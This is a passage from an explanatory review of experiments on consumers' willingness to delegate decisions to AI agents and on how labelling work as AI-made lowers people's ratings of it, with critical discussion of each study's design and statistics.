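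Solove also argues that people cannot manage their own privacy, because the task is vast and never ends. The woman with the cancelled flight would have to estimate p and C for every app she uses, and again whenever a company changed its policy. He would rather have the law regulate how companies use, keep and pass on data than give people more decisions to make. The privacy label in the leak experiment gives some idea of how such protection might affect the use of AI, because it removed the risk that people would otherwise have to estimate. In the second round, 80% of those who had bought the label chose the AI, compared with 43% of the rest, though the difference is partly because people who were keen on the AI had bid more for the label.

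## Experiments on handing decisions to AI

People who let an AI agent read their email must still decide whether to let it act on what it finds. Before AI agents existed, researchers studied similar decisions by having people choose whether to rely on statistical models that predicted students' success or airline traffic. These tasks resemble everyday shopping less than those in later experiments do, but participants earned real money for choosing the better forecaster.

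### Seeing a model make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play the part of a business school admissions officer. Participants used details such as test scores and work experience to predict how past students had ranked among their classmates, and a statistical model made predictions from the same details. Most participants began with 15 practice students and saw the model's errors, their own, or both, while a control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

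The model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But participants who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. The published test statistics imply that seeing both the model and the human forecast reduced the share choosing the model by up to about 41 percentage points. In the largest of the five experiments, 1,036 people ranked American states by number of airline passengers, and the reduction was at most about 16 points. The model's errors in that experiment were about half the size of the participants' own.

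Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans who make the same mistakes. In the admissions experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5 among people who had not seen it perform and 2.5 to 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

Before any practice in the airline task, people expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. After seeing both at work, they expected 16 and 9, about half as many. Even these estimates were far too high, since the model got about six right and the participants about two. It was therefore reasonable to lose some confidence in the model, but not to bet against it. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

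In another experiment, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Seeing the model's errors still reduced the share who chose the model, by up to about 24 percentage points, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the effect.

### A small say in the result

A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted high-school students' percentiles on a maths test and knew the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They chose between using their own forecasts and the model's, under different rules about changing the model's forecasts. An earlier draft of the paper also includes a version with the airline task.

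| Task | What participants could change | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Maths scores, 288 people in a laboratory | Nothing | 32% |
| | Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Maths scores, 816 people online | Nothing | 47% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
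| Airline passengers, 1,040 people online | Nothing | 47% |
| | Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 77% |
| | Every forecast, by up to 5 ranks | 75% |

Almost as many participants chose to use the model when they could change its result by two percentiles as when they could change it by ten, even though two percentiles can barely correct a model that is off by 17.5. Participants therefore seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the power to improve it. This fits the definition of consumer autonomy as a feeling, which can grow a lot when a person's actual influence grows only a little.

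In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use forecasts they could modify when the forecasts came from another participant instead of an algorithm. Some apparent AI aversion may therefore be reluctance to hand over a decision completely, whether to an AI or to another person.

In the maths task, people who could make changes also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the model. But in the airline task, those who could overrule ten forecasts did no better than those who could overrule none, partly because their changes were large. A company could therefore attract customers by letting them override its AI, even if their changes made the service worse.

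All these participants chose before they had used the model. In a third experiment, people first completed a round of forecasts and learned how well they had done. Those who had been free to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and more likely to choose an algorithm for the next round, so letting people adjust a model can keep them using it after they see its errors.

### When people prefer the algorithm

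Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a preference in the opposite direction. Their participants estimated a quantity, received advice and then gave a final estimate. The measure was how far they moved:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears the advice "163" and changes her answer to 152. She has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so she gave it a weight of 45%. Within an experiment, everyone received the same advice, and only its stated source varied.

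| Task | Weight on advice from an algorithm | Weight on advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 45% | 30% |
| Next week's chart position of a song | 37% | 21% |
| How much a stranger would like a possible date | 38% | 26% |
| A person's weight, with one other participant as the human adviser | 50% | 35% |

For the first row, d is 0.42. The results surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating task, and on average the researchers expected people's advice to carry 14 points more weight than the algorithm's.

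In the last experiment in the table, a separate group of 52 people could choose their adviser, and 75% chose the algorithm. This addresses the objection that participants saw only one source and might have preferred a human if they could compare the two. But the human adviser was one random stranger, so choosing the algorithm was sensible. The first three rows are better evidence of appreciation because the human advice there came from many people.

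These findings conflict less with the 2015 experiments than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake, and most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also chose the model when they had no information about its performance. People who receive advice also still give the final answer themselves, so the system has little autonomy. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. National security experts also relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

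*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) distinguishes refusing an algorithm that performs better from a "softer" form of aversion, in which people prefer humans without clear evidence about which performs better. Most consumers who turn down an AI agent lack such evidence. A shopper rarely knows whether an agent would pick a better camera than she would, so her refusal need not be a mistake. She may also have reasons unrelated to accuracy.

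### Loss of control

Frank and Otterbring (2023), in *Autonomy, Power and the Special Case of Scarcity*, asked 710 British and American adults to imagine buying a digital camera with the help of an AI assistant. For half of them, the assistant would send a notification when the potential savings were highest, and for the other half, it would buy the camera at that moment. On a seven-point scale, people rated their likelihood of using the assistant at 4.85 if it sent a notification and 3.70 if it made the purchase (d = −0.61). Both assistants were AI, so this comparison measures a dislike of system autonomy, not whether people would have preferred a human. The result was almost identical in the two countries.

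The gap was larger when people could compare the two versions. In a pilot study, 190 Americans rated both kinds of assistant for buying a television, giving them averages of 4.75 and 2.56. That 2.19-point gap is nearly twice the 1.15-point gap in the camera experiment, although the product also differed. When 417 Americans chose between the two assistants for buying a vacuum cleaner, only 15.6% chose the one that would buy it for them.

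Frank and Otterbring attribute people's dislike of autonomous assistants to a feeling of powerlessness. In an experiment with 241 people, making the assistant autonomous lowered adoption intentions by 1.48 points. Adjusting for participants' sense of power reduced the drop to 0.92 points, so powerlessness could account for about 38% of the effect. But participants rated their sense of power after stating their intentions, and one item was "I can get the AI to listen to what I say". Someone whose assistant buys without asking may disagree with that item because it doesn't describe the assistant, even if they don't feel powerless.

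More than half of the effect remains unexplained, and fear of a bad purchase is an obvious possible explanation. The autonomous assistant spends the customer's money, and no spending limit or right of return appears in the summary of the scenario. Researchers could test this by promising some participants a full refund for any purchase they regret. If those participants still refuse the autonomous assistant, financial risk is unlikely to be the main reason.

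Shortages made people slightly more willing to give up control. When good vacuum cleaners were about to sell out, the share choosing the autonomous assistant rose from 15.6% to 21.1%, though nearly four in five still wanted to buy for themselves. Frank and Otterbring argue that handing over a decision feels less like losing power during a shortage. In a further experiment about Black Friday, the indirect effect through powerlessness shrank from −0.31 to −0.06, but the confidence interval for the change almost reached zero. A simpler explanation for the vacuum cleaner result is that speed matters more when goods are selling out, so some people accept the same loss of control for a larger benefit.

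In the follow-up by Dietvorst and colleagues, people used the model more when its forecasts were not final. This suggests that AI autonomy discourages acceptance, although Frank and Otterbring cite the study as suggesting the opposite. Schweitzer and Van den Hende (2016), in *To Be or Not to Be in Thrall to the March*, also found that autonomous smart products made people feel disempowered and less inclined to adopt them. A design that let users intervene reduced the feeling of disempowerment.

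"Control" can mean making a choice yourself or influencing its outcome. Earlier research had conflated the two, so Chen, Slade and colleagues developed a questionnaire to separate them in *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*. A customer who sets a strict budget and lets the agent choose a camera gives up the choice but keeps some control over the outcome. The shopping experiments took away both the choice and control over the outcome.

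### Loss of a meaningful activity

An AI agent that asks permission before every step would satisfy people who fear losing control, but not those who want to do the task themselves. Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni argued in 2018 that people resist automation when an activity expresses who they are. In *Meaning of Manual Labor Impedes Consumer Adoption of Autonomous Products*, De Bellis, Johar and Poletti (2023) studied a related reason, the tendency to find meaning in manual work. In field studies and experiments, people who scored high on a measure of this tendency rated autonomous products less favourably and adopted them less often.

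According to Columbia Business School's *Meaning in the age of autonomy*, these people were sceptical of products that take over a whole task but not of products that take over part of one, so a general dislike of technology is unlikely to explain their scepticism. The comparison cannot show whether they were reacting to a loss of meaning or a loss of control, because a robot that does all the cooking also leaves its owner less to decide.

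De Bellis and colleagues provided a better test by trying to offset the resistance. They drew people's attention to other sources of meaning, for example by stressing that a robot frees time for meaningful activities. This worked even though it gave people no extra control over the robot, so meaning seems to matter separately from control.

This finding partly answers the question Puntoni and colleagues raised about tasks people do for the result and tasks that reflect who they are. But finding meaning in a task differs somewhat from building an identity on it. Someone can find washing up satisfying without thinking of herself as a person who washes up. Writing a therapy journal is much closer to identity, and if the writing is the point, the time saved by delegating it would hardly make up for the loss. In the delegation survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people wanted less automation where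 they expected it to make life less fulfilling, which fits this account.

### The belief that AI ignores individual differences

People may also refuse because they believe an AI will treat them as a typical case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge called this "uniqueness neglect" in their 2019 research on medical AI. It could explain why a patient rejects an automated diagnosis even though she doesn't want to diagnose herself and can still refuse treatment.

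The 2015 forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues provide some evidence that people hold this belief. Participants compared the model with a human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better), with 3 meaning they were equal. The averages in two experiments were 3.60 and 3.48 for "treating each student individually", compared with 2.94 and 2.89 for treating each state individually in the airline task. People seem to doubt a model's ability to handle individual cases mainly when the cases are human beings.

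The comparison has weaknesses. The student experiments were run in a university laboratory and the state experiments online, and the model outperformed humans by more in the airline task. The ratings also don't show that the belief influenced anyone's choice.

Logg and colleagues' dating experiment counts against a broad version of uniqueness neglect. Participants read about Julia or Mike and predicted what he or she would think of a possible date. Romantic taste is highly individual, yet participants gave an algorithm's advice more weight than advice from other people. But Julia and Mike were strangers, and people know much more about their own peculiarities. An experiment could ask the same participants to take advice about Julia's date and about their own. Uniqueness neglect predicts that they would trust the algorithm less about their own.

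Frank and Otterbring say their results rule out a need for uniqueness as an explanation for the dislike of autonomous assistants. But their questionnaire measured people's desire for unusual products, with statements such as "I am very attracted to rare objects". A person can have no interest in rare objects and still believe that her back pain is unlike anyone else's. The experiments therefore do not rule out uniqueness neglect.

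### What makes people more willing to delegate

One might expect customers to delegate more decisions to companies they trust. *In companies we trust* (Frank, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2023) reports a March 2021 survey of 503 Danish adults about companies they had recently used, from a list of 23 that included grocers, mobile operators and streaming services. Each person rated up to four companies and imagined two new AI services from each. One made personalised recommendations, and the other made decisions, such as renewing subscriptions or ordering goods.

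People were more likely to want an AI service from a company they trusted, but trust made less difference when the AI would decide for them. In a separate test that may explain this, 81 Danes rated how well each service matched their image of the company they trusted most and the one they trusted least.

| AI service | Fit with most trusted company (1–7) | Fit with least trusted company (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
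| Recommends | 5.04 | 4.54 |
| Decides | 3.38 | 3.75 |

An AI that makes decisions seemed a poor fit for both companies, and slightly more so for the trusted one. Frank and colleagues explain that such services are new and so don't match a familiar brand. The kind of trust may also matter, since someone can trust a grocer to deliver what she orders without trusting it to decide what she eats, especially as the grocer earns more when she buys more.

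This survey did not vary trust, so it cannot show that gaining customers' trust would make them delegate decisions. The analysis accounted for people who rate everything highly, but someone who likes a particular company may still rate both its trustworthiness and its hypothetical services highly for that reason alone.

People may value a say in an AI tool's answers more when a task is harder, but the evidence is weak. In Han and Ko's experiment, when the task was to write a short essay from government reports, participants with a say trusted the tool more than those without (5.16 compared with 4.90 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied (5.52 compared with 5.20). When the task was to pick five keywords from a paragraph, the differences were too small to rule out chance.

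Han and Ko conclude that autonomy matters more for hard tasks, but none of their three direct tests found a significant difference between the effects on the hard and easy tasks (p was 0.32 for trust, 0.17 for satisfaction and 0.10 for intention to use the tool). They do report a significant difference for the feeling of autonomy itself (p = 0.018), but the F statistic of 2.13 printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.15. The tasks may also have been too similar, since participants rated the difficulty of the supposedly easy one at 5.32 out of 7 and the hard one at 5.84.

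In a second experiment, Han and Ko compared three ways of designing an AI service. Sharing responsibility for the decision with the user raised perceived autonomy, trust and satisfaction the most. Explanations of the AI's output and opportunities to give feedback had limited effects on their own. Together with the forecasting experiments, this suggests that people want to take part in a decision and that explaining the output does little to make up for leaving them out.

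Keeping the final say uses up some of the time that delegation should save. If an assistant finds the lowest price overnight and has to wait for approval, the offer may be gone before the shopper wakes up. The forecasting experiments suggest a compromise may be possible, since participants found being able to make very small changes nearly as attractive as being able to make larger ones. A spending limit or an hour in which to cancel might therefore reassure shoppers almost as much as approving every purchase, but buying differs enough from forecasting that this needs its own test.

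### From imagined assistants to real ones

The camera purchases in Frank and Otterbring's experiments were hypothetical. That is unlikely to explain the preference for having a say, because the preference also appeared in the forecasting experiments, where people's choices affected their pay. De Bellis and colleagues found resistance in both field studies and experiments.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize. The camera experiment compared an assistant that only sends a notification with one that buys without sending any, and many designs fall between the two. For example, the woman with the cancelled flight let her agent buy a ticket but capped the price at 200 euros. Her decision does not contradict the experiments, which did not offer such a limit.

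The imagined assistants also differed very little in convenience. Both watched prices and picked the moment to buy, and the autonomous one also made the purchase. Keeping the benefit nearly constant helps isolate the objection to system autonomy, but it makes the results a poor guide to behaviour when the benefit is large. Participants who refused the autonomous assistant would have had to do little more than click to buy, whereas a stranded passenger who refuses an agent's help may spend the evening in a queue.

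In another camera experiment with 392 Americans, people who often used AI assistants such as Siri or ChatGPT were more willing to use the shopping assistant, but they disliked the autonomous version about as much as everyone else. However, using Siri or ChatGPT gives people little experience of letting AI spend their money, and Frank and Otterbring expect acceptance to grow as people gain experience with autonomous AI.

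The 2015 forecasting experiments suggest that acceptance could also fall once people see errors. Participants in those experiments learned the right answer after every practice forecast, but consumers may not notice every mistake an AI agent makes. A traveller will notice a flight booked for the wrong day, while a shopper may never learn that a better camera was available at the same price. If visible mistakes drive people away, an agent that books travel could lose customers faster than one that buys cameras, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

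Real customers also do not always have the choice that participants had. People who saw only the autonomous assistant rated their likelihood of using it at 3.70, just below the midpoint of 4, though answers varied widely. When both versions were available, fewer than one in six people chose the autonomous one. A company that offers only that version may therefore attract many users who would rather be asked, and their objection would not be visible in its usage figures. Researchers could measure this objection by giving shoppers a real budget, randomly assigning them an agent that buys or an agent that asks, and later letting them switch.

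## Experiments that label the same work as human-made or AI-made

A shopper who won't let an AI agent choose her camera objects to the agent making that decision for her. A thank-you note from a shop involves no such decision, but she may still like it less once she learns that AI wrote it. In a Gartner survey, half of American consumers said they would rather buy from brands that avoid generative AI in such content. They may expect the content to be worse or dislike its origin regardless of quality, and a poll can't distinguish between these reasons.

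### One text, two labels

Suppose readers prefer a novelist's story to one by ChatGPT, and know which is which. The gap between their ratings has two parts:

difference in ratings = difference in quality + effect of believing that AI wrote it

In a label experiment, all readers rate the same story. The researcher randomly assigns them to two groups, telling one that an AI wrote the story and the other that a person did. Because the text is identical, any gap in ratings larger than chance would produce must come from the label.

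In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report 16 such experiments on creative writing, with 27,491 participants in total. The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Most of the texts came from ChatGPT, so the label might have prompted readers to notice real flaws in them. But in the last experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human authors, and those who believed an AI had written the stories still found them less appealing.

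One limit of this design is that the text never changes, so the results don't show whether AI writes well, as Raj stressed in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Another is that people usually give their ratings afterwards, as *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out. A label may change what they see in the work or only what they are willing to say about it. For example, a reader who disapproves of AI may enjoy a story as much as anyone and still give it a lower rating.

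In two of their experiments, Raj and colleagues also measured readers' ambivalence, using the index described earlier. The AI label made the texts less appealing, though apparently only a little, and had no detectable effect on ambivalence.

### Emotional messages from companies

In *The AI-Authorship Effect*, Kirk and Givi (2025) applied the method to marketing messages that express a feeling. In one scenario, described in a press release on Newswise, participants imagined that a salesman had helped them buy a set of weights and then sent them a heartfelt note saying their purchase had inspired him. Some believed he had written the note himself, and others believed AI had generated it. The AI group was less willing to recommend the store and more likely to switch to another brand. Many in that group also gave the store a poor rating on a simulated review site.

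In seven experiments, Kirk and Givi found that believing AI had written an emotional message reduced positive word of mouth and customer loyalty. They preregistered the experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. The messages expressed different emotions, came from businesses and individual employees, and included personal notes and mass mailings.

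Their explanation is that people who think AI wrote the note find it less authentic, which causes moral disgust, the revulsion people feel at a wrong such as a betrayal, and that this disgust makes them less loyal. The idea builds on the theory in *Inauthenticity aversion* that people judge something inauthentic when they detect a mismatch between what it claims to be and what it is, and that they treat the mismatch as a moral transgression. On this view, a salesman who uses software to feign inspiration does something worse than saying nothing.

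Kirk and Givi then changed the situation in ways that should make the mismatch smaller or larger.

| What changed | Penalty for AI authorship | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| The message was factual instead of emotional | Smaller | It claims no feeling |
| AI only edited the message | Smaller | The thought was still the sender's |
| The AI signed the message itself | Smaller | Nobody claims to have written it who didn't |
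| People believed that AI writes most marketing | Smaller | They did not expect a human author |
| People believed that the sender had reused an existing message | Reversed | A human who copies a feeling is faking it too |

The change to the signature is the most informative of these changes. In one version, a memo was signed "The Summit Apparel AI Chatbot" instead of with a company representative's name. An AI wrote the memo in both versions, with equally little human effort, yet people objected less when the signature named the AI. General dislike of AI writing therefore cannot be the whole explanation. People also penalised a human who passed on second-hand emotion more than they penalised an AI, which supports the same conclusion.

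The order of the steps in the chain is less certain than the penalty. Moral disgust accounted for part of the effect in all seven experiments, and perceived authenticity did so in the two that tested the full chain. But the same participants rated both, so someone disgusted by the salesman's note may call it inauthentic for that reason. The path models of shopping surveys have the same problem, but random assignment in these experiments establishes that the label came before both ratings.

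### Sincerity, effort and cultural origin

Foroudi, Robson and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Customer Engagement Through Artificial Intelligence Authenticity*, describe authenticity as the match between a thing and a "referent", whatever people compare it with. Studies of AI-made work use the word "authenticity" for matches with at least three different referents.

| Sense of authenticity | What people want to know | What should reduce the objection |
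|---|---|---|
| Sincerity | Does the sender feel what the message expresses? | The sender supplies the thought, or nobody claims the feeling |
| Human effort | Did a person put time and skill into it? | More human work on the piece |
| Cultural origin | Does it come from the tradition it appears to belong to? | Makers who belong to the tradition or know it well |

Sincerity, effort and cultural origin can vary separately. A busy manager who tells an assistant "thank her, I mean it" is sincere but makes little effort. A painter who spends a month copying another people's sacred patterns for tourists makes a great effort, but buyers may still doubt the work's cultural origin. Someone who objects only to insincerity should not object to a delivery notice that a chatbot signs as itself, but the signature gives someone who values effort no reason to prefer that notice to an unsigned one.

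Kirk and Givi's results best fit an explanation based on sincerity. Fiction is different because the narrator of a short story is not assumed to be the author, and readers don't expect the author to have felt everything the narrator feels. If sincerity were behind the penalty for AI stories, the penalty should be larger when a text is emotional or in the first person. Raj and colleagues varied both, as well as whether the characters were humans, animals, aliens or robots, and found no consistent difference. In several of the experiments, the penalty disappeared after adjusting for how much effort readers thought the writing had taken. Adjusting for perceived authenticity also removed the penalty in every experiment that measured it, but readers who call a story inauthentic may simply mean that nobody worked on it.

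The two sets of experiments gave different results for AI as an assistant. Kirk and Givi found a smaller penalty when AI only edited a message, but in the experiment with prize-winning stories, readers penalised a person who had written "using an AI model" as much as an AI working alone. The word "using" may explain this, because it could mean anything from checking commas to generating the whole story. People seem to assume the latter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Altay and Gilardi that links scepticism about AI-labelled headlines to an assumption that AI did all the work. Readers might therefore penalise an author less if the label specified what the AI contributed than if it were vague.

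Writers care about sincerity too. New York Institute of Technology's *The Emotional Cost of AI-Written Messages* (2026) reports later work by Kirk and others, which found that people often felt guilty when they had AI write heartfelt messages and passed them off as their own. John Seabrook's unease about his email to his son was a milder case.

### Designs from a minority culture

An experiment on clothing comes closest to the third sense. In *How AI disclosure influences consumers' purchase intention toward AI-generated Chinese ethnic-minority fashion*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI to generate 120 designs based on the traditional costume of the Tujia, an ethnic minority in China. Experts in fashion, ethnic costume and cultural heritage helped choose the best six. All 410 participants saw the same six designs, but half the participants saw the words "AI-generated" beside each picture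 and the other half saw no information about the maker.

The authenticity questions covered culture but not feeling or labour. Participants rated whether the designs reflected the characteristics of traditional costume, preserved its motifs and had an authentic ethnic style. They also rated the designs' beauty, how close they felt to the culture, how useful the clothes would be (for everyday wear, for example) and their intention to buy similar ones.

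The label lowered all of these ratings. Wei and colleagues estimated a path model in which the label affects ratings of beauty and cultural closeness, which in turn affect ratings of usefulness and authenticity. Adding up the published paths gives the total effect of the label on each rating, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Total effect of the label |
|---|---|
| Beauty | −0.39 |
| Cultural closeness | −0.43 |
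| Usefulness | −0.49 |
| Authenticity | −0.52 |
| Intention to buy | −0.44 |

Authenticity fell the most, though not by much. This result is also the most puzzling, because both groups saw the same pictures and could check whether a motif was present. Wei and colleagues suggest that people doubt whether AI understands what the symbols mean. That could explain the lower authenticity ratings, but it less easily explains why a jacket would seem less suitable for everyday wear. A general dislike of the AI label that lowered ratings on every question would explain the whole pattern.

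Authenticity also had only a modest effect on purchase intention. Of the 0.44 drop, about 0.35 came through ratings of usefulness and 0.09 through ratings of authenticity. This split depends on the model, which has no direct path from the label to purchase intention, so the effect of any other reason to avoid AI designs is counted under one of the measured ratings. Authenticity mattered more to people who felt resistance to AI in ethnic fashion, but Wei and colleagues measured this resistance only after telling everyone that AI had made the designs.

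Wei and colleagues recruited participants through social networks, and four in five were aged 18 to 24, so older buyers may react differently. The questionnaire included no check that participants had noticed the label. If some missed it, the effect on those who read it is larger than the table shows.

The experiment also had no human designer to compare with the AI, so it cannot isolate the effect of cultural origin. A better test would attribute the same six designs to a Tujia designer, a designer from elsewhere or an AI. If the outsider did as badly as the AI, people would be objecting to the designs' cultural origin, but if the outsider did as well as the Tujia designer, they would be objecting to the use of AI.

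Souvenirs raise a similar problem, since tourists buy them as a piece of the place they visited. Kim, Shin and Shin (2026) found in *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs* that limited-time cues eased the negative reaction to AI-designed souvenirs. A deadline doesn't change a souvenir's origin, so people may have thought less about authenticity when they had to hurry.

### Experiments where the label made little difference

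The best evidence against a large role for authenticity comes from people spending their own money and time. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a short biography of the author Jason Brown and a story "representative" of his work. GPT-4 had written the story, but only half of the participants were told this, and the rest were left to assume Brown had written it. The story, about a professor struggling with the rise of AI, broke off halfway. Participants then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes they would spend copying out text to get it. A randomly drawn price decided whether they got the ending, as in the bids for a privacy label in the leak experiment.

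People who knew that ChatGPT had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower. They found it less authentic, less atmospheric and more predictable. Yet the two groups' average offers of money and time differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and the AI group spent only about 2% less time reading. Even the 37% who said they valued, or would have valued, human writing more offered about the same amount under either label, although the AI label lowered their ratings by half a standard deviation.

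Abel and Johnson conclude that a bias in people's judgements may not affect what they pay. They may be right, but the experiment probably could not have detected an effect of the size the ratings imply. Each standard deviation in the ratings was associated with 4.8 cents in willingness to pay, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations predicts a drop of about 1.3 cents. Based on the reported p-value, even a drop of around 2 cents is compatible with the data. Participants were also halfway through a story and may have wanted to know the ending regardless of who wrote it. Having them choose between two unread books, one labelled as AI-written, would be a stricter test of whether they are indifferent to the label.

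Similarly, in one experiment by Raj and colleagues, the label had no detectable effect on whether 864 participants would give up a ten-cent bonus to read another text, though the stakes were again tiny.

Labels also make little difference to some practical messages. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* describes an experiment with arguments for public policies. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 percentage points, and the effect was about the same whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody, even though 92% of participants said they believed the label. Kirkby, Baumgarth and Henseler (2023), in *To disclose or not disclose, is no longer the question*, concluded that brands can safely disclose AI use in product descriptions and chatbot text. Both results fit Kirk and Givi's finding about factual messages,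 because an argument or a list of features can be sound whoever wrote it.

The evidence on advertising for ordinary products is less clear. In *Examining the effect of AI advertising involvement disclosure on advertising value*, Bui (2025) showed 358 people an AI-made advertisement for an invented brand of trainers. Disclosing the use of AI lowered purchase intentions and the advertisement's perceived value, partly by making it less credible, and people's attitudes to AI influenced the size of the effect. However, everyone had answered questions about AI beforehand, so even the group without a disclosure had reason to suspect that the advertisement was AI-made. If they did, the experiment probably understated the effect of disclosure.

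None of these experiments found that an AI label raised ratings on average. The closest result to a positive effect is Kirk and Givi's reversal for reused messages, in which the AI did well only because the human did worse.

### Telling buyers that an AI learned from people

If people mind the absence of a human, a company might point out that its AI learned from humans. Dharmaputri, Nyilasy and colleagues (2026), in *The effects of human training data (HTD) explanation on purchase intention*, tested statements such as one that a car's AI had trained on how millions of real drivers would react. They expected a kind of contagion, in which buyers might feel that human "essence" had passed into the AI, much as people pay high prices for a celebrity's old belongings as if these held something of their owner. They measured this by asking participants to choose among pairs of circles labelled "Human"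 and "AI" that overlapped to different degrees.

| Product | Participants | Intention to buy with the explanation (1–7) | Without it | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 195 | 3.72 | 3.21 | 0.27 |
| Self-driving car, repeated | 298 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 0.03 |
| Ready-made meals | 273 | 4.67 | 4.54 | 0.09 |

Here a positive d means the explanation helped. Dharmaputri and colleagues report the first result as significant (p = 0.029), but that value comes from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-sided value is about 0.057. The average of the three results, weighted by sample size, is about 0.12 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.03 to 0.26), so the explanation may help a little or not at all.

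It did lead people to see more human essence in the AI in the second and third experiments, and those who saw more were more eager to buy. But that link is a correlation, and people who already like AI may choose both the overlapping circles and the high purchase ratings. In the meals experiment, the indirect effect was no longer clearly different from zero after adjustment for earlier attitudes to AI.

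In a fourth experiment, 376 people considered companion robots for an aged-care home. The explanation appeared to lower interest among people who already trusted AI, but only those who scored above 8.24 on a nine-point trust scale, and the evidence that trust changed the explanation's effect was weak (p = 0.08). The comparison group also learned that the robots had trained on "best aged care practices", which may have sounded better than copying ordinary staff.

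The results may be weak because training data provides none of the three kinds of authenticity. The millions of past drivers or diners whose data trained the AI did not make the product for the buyer, and their data does not make a thank-you note sincere. Cultural origin is the most likely exception. Buyers might value a Tujia design more if the AI had learned from Tujia weavers, or they might ask whether the weavers had agreed to it. Dharmaputri and colleagues did not test such products.

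### Whether people think of AI without a label

Labelling work as human-made or AI-made gives people information, but it also makes them think about who or what made it, which they might not have done otherwise. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, separated these effects. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email, such as a friend's thank-you letter or a job application, from someone called Alex. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Participants rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence, and Zhu and Molnar combined the ratings into a scale with an average of zero.

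| What participants knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about who wrote it | 0.43 |
| Alex or a chatbot may have written it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it, and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The difference between the first and last rows is d = −1.69, several times the effect on ratings of stories. Part of the difference is a fair inference rather than a bias, because a well-written application is evidence of diligence only if the applicant wrote it. The last row also describes an extreme case, in which Alex did not change a word.

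The second row matters most for everyday life. People who were told nothing about the email's author judged Alex as favourably as those who knew that Alex had written it. Mentioning that AI might have been used lowered impressions of Alex (d = −0.51), though it told readers nothing about this particular email. Those who were told nothing had evidently not considered that possibility, even though 46% of the sample had used AI to write or edit messages in the past two weeks.

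Frequent users of AI were not more suspicious either. Molnar reports in The Conversation that, in two experiments with more than 1,300 people, they penalised disclosed AI slightly less than others did. Without a disclosure, they assumed a human author just as readily.

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to assume that a human made an unlabelled artwork when they like it, whatever its real source. Disclosure might therefore do the most harm to the AI works people like best, though the study included no purchases that could confirm this.

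Labelling some items can also change how people judge unlabelled ones. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims those images illustrated. But participants also became more sceptical of true claims with labelled images and more receptive to false claims with unlabelled, human-made images, as if they took the missing label as a sign that the claim was true.

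Label experiments therefore measure how people react once they know that AI made something, not how often the objection arises. A customer who cares a great deal about sincerity may enjoy an AI's thank-you note for years because it never occurs to her to ask who wrote it. Her attitude and behaviour would conflict only if she knew that an AI had written it.

### Whether the penalty will fade

There is little sign so far that the penalty for AI-labelled work is fading. Raj and colleagues saw no decline across experiments run between March 2023 and June 2024. *Art-ificial Intelligence*, an early version of their work, had reported no meaningful effect for short stories, so if anything the penalty became clearer. But fifteen months is a short time, and the models and the public's experience of them have changed a lot since. The fashion experiment, published in October 2026, still found a drop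 of around half a standard deviation in authenticity, though it tested a different product in a different country.

Two findings suggest that the penalty depends on what people regard as normal. Kirk and Givi found a smaller effect among people who believed that AI writes most marketing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), in its account of the "Replicant Effect", cites an experiment with Airbnb hosts' profiles. Believing that AI had written a profile lowered trust in the host only when people thought they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. If every host uses AI, its use doesn't distinguish one host from another. On this account, the penalty should be greatest during the transition to AI, while some people still write for themselves.

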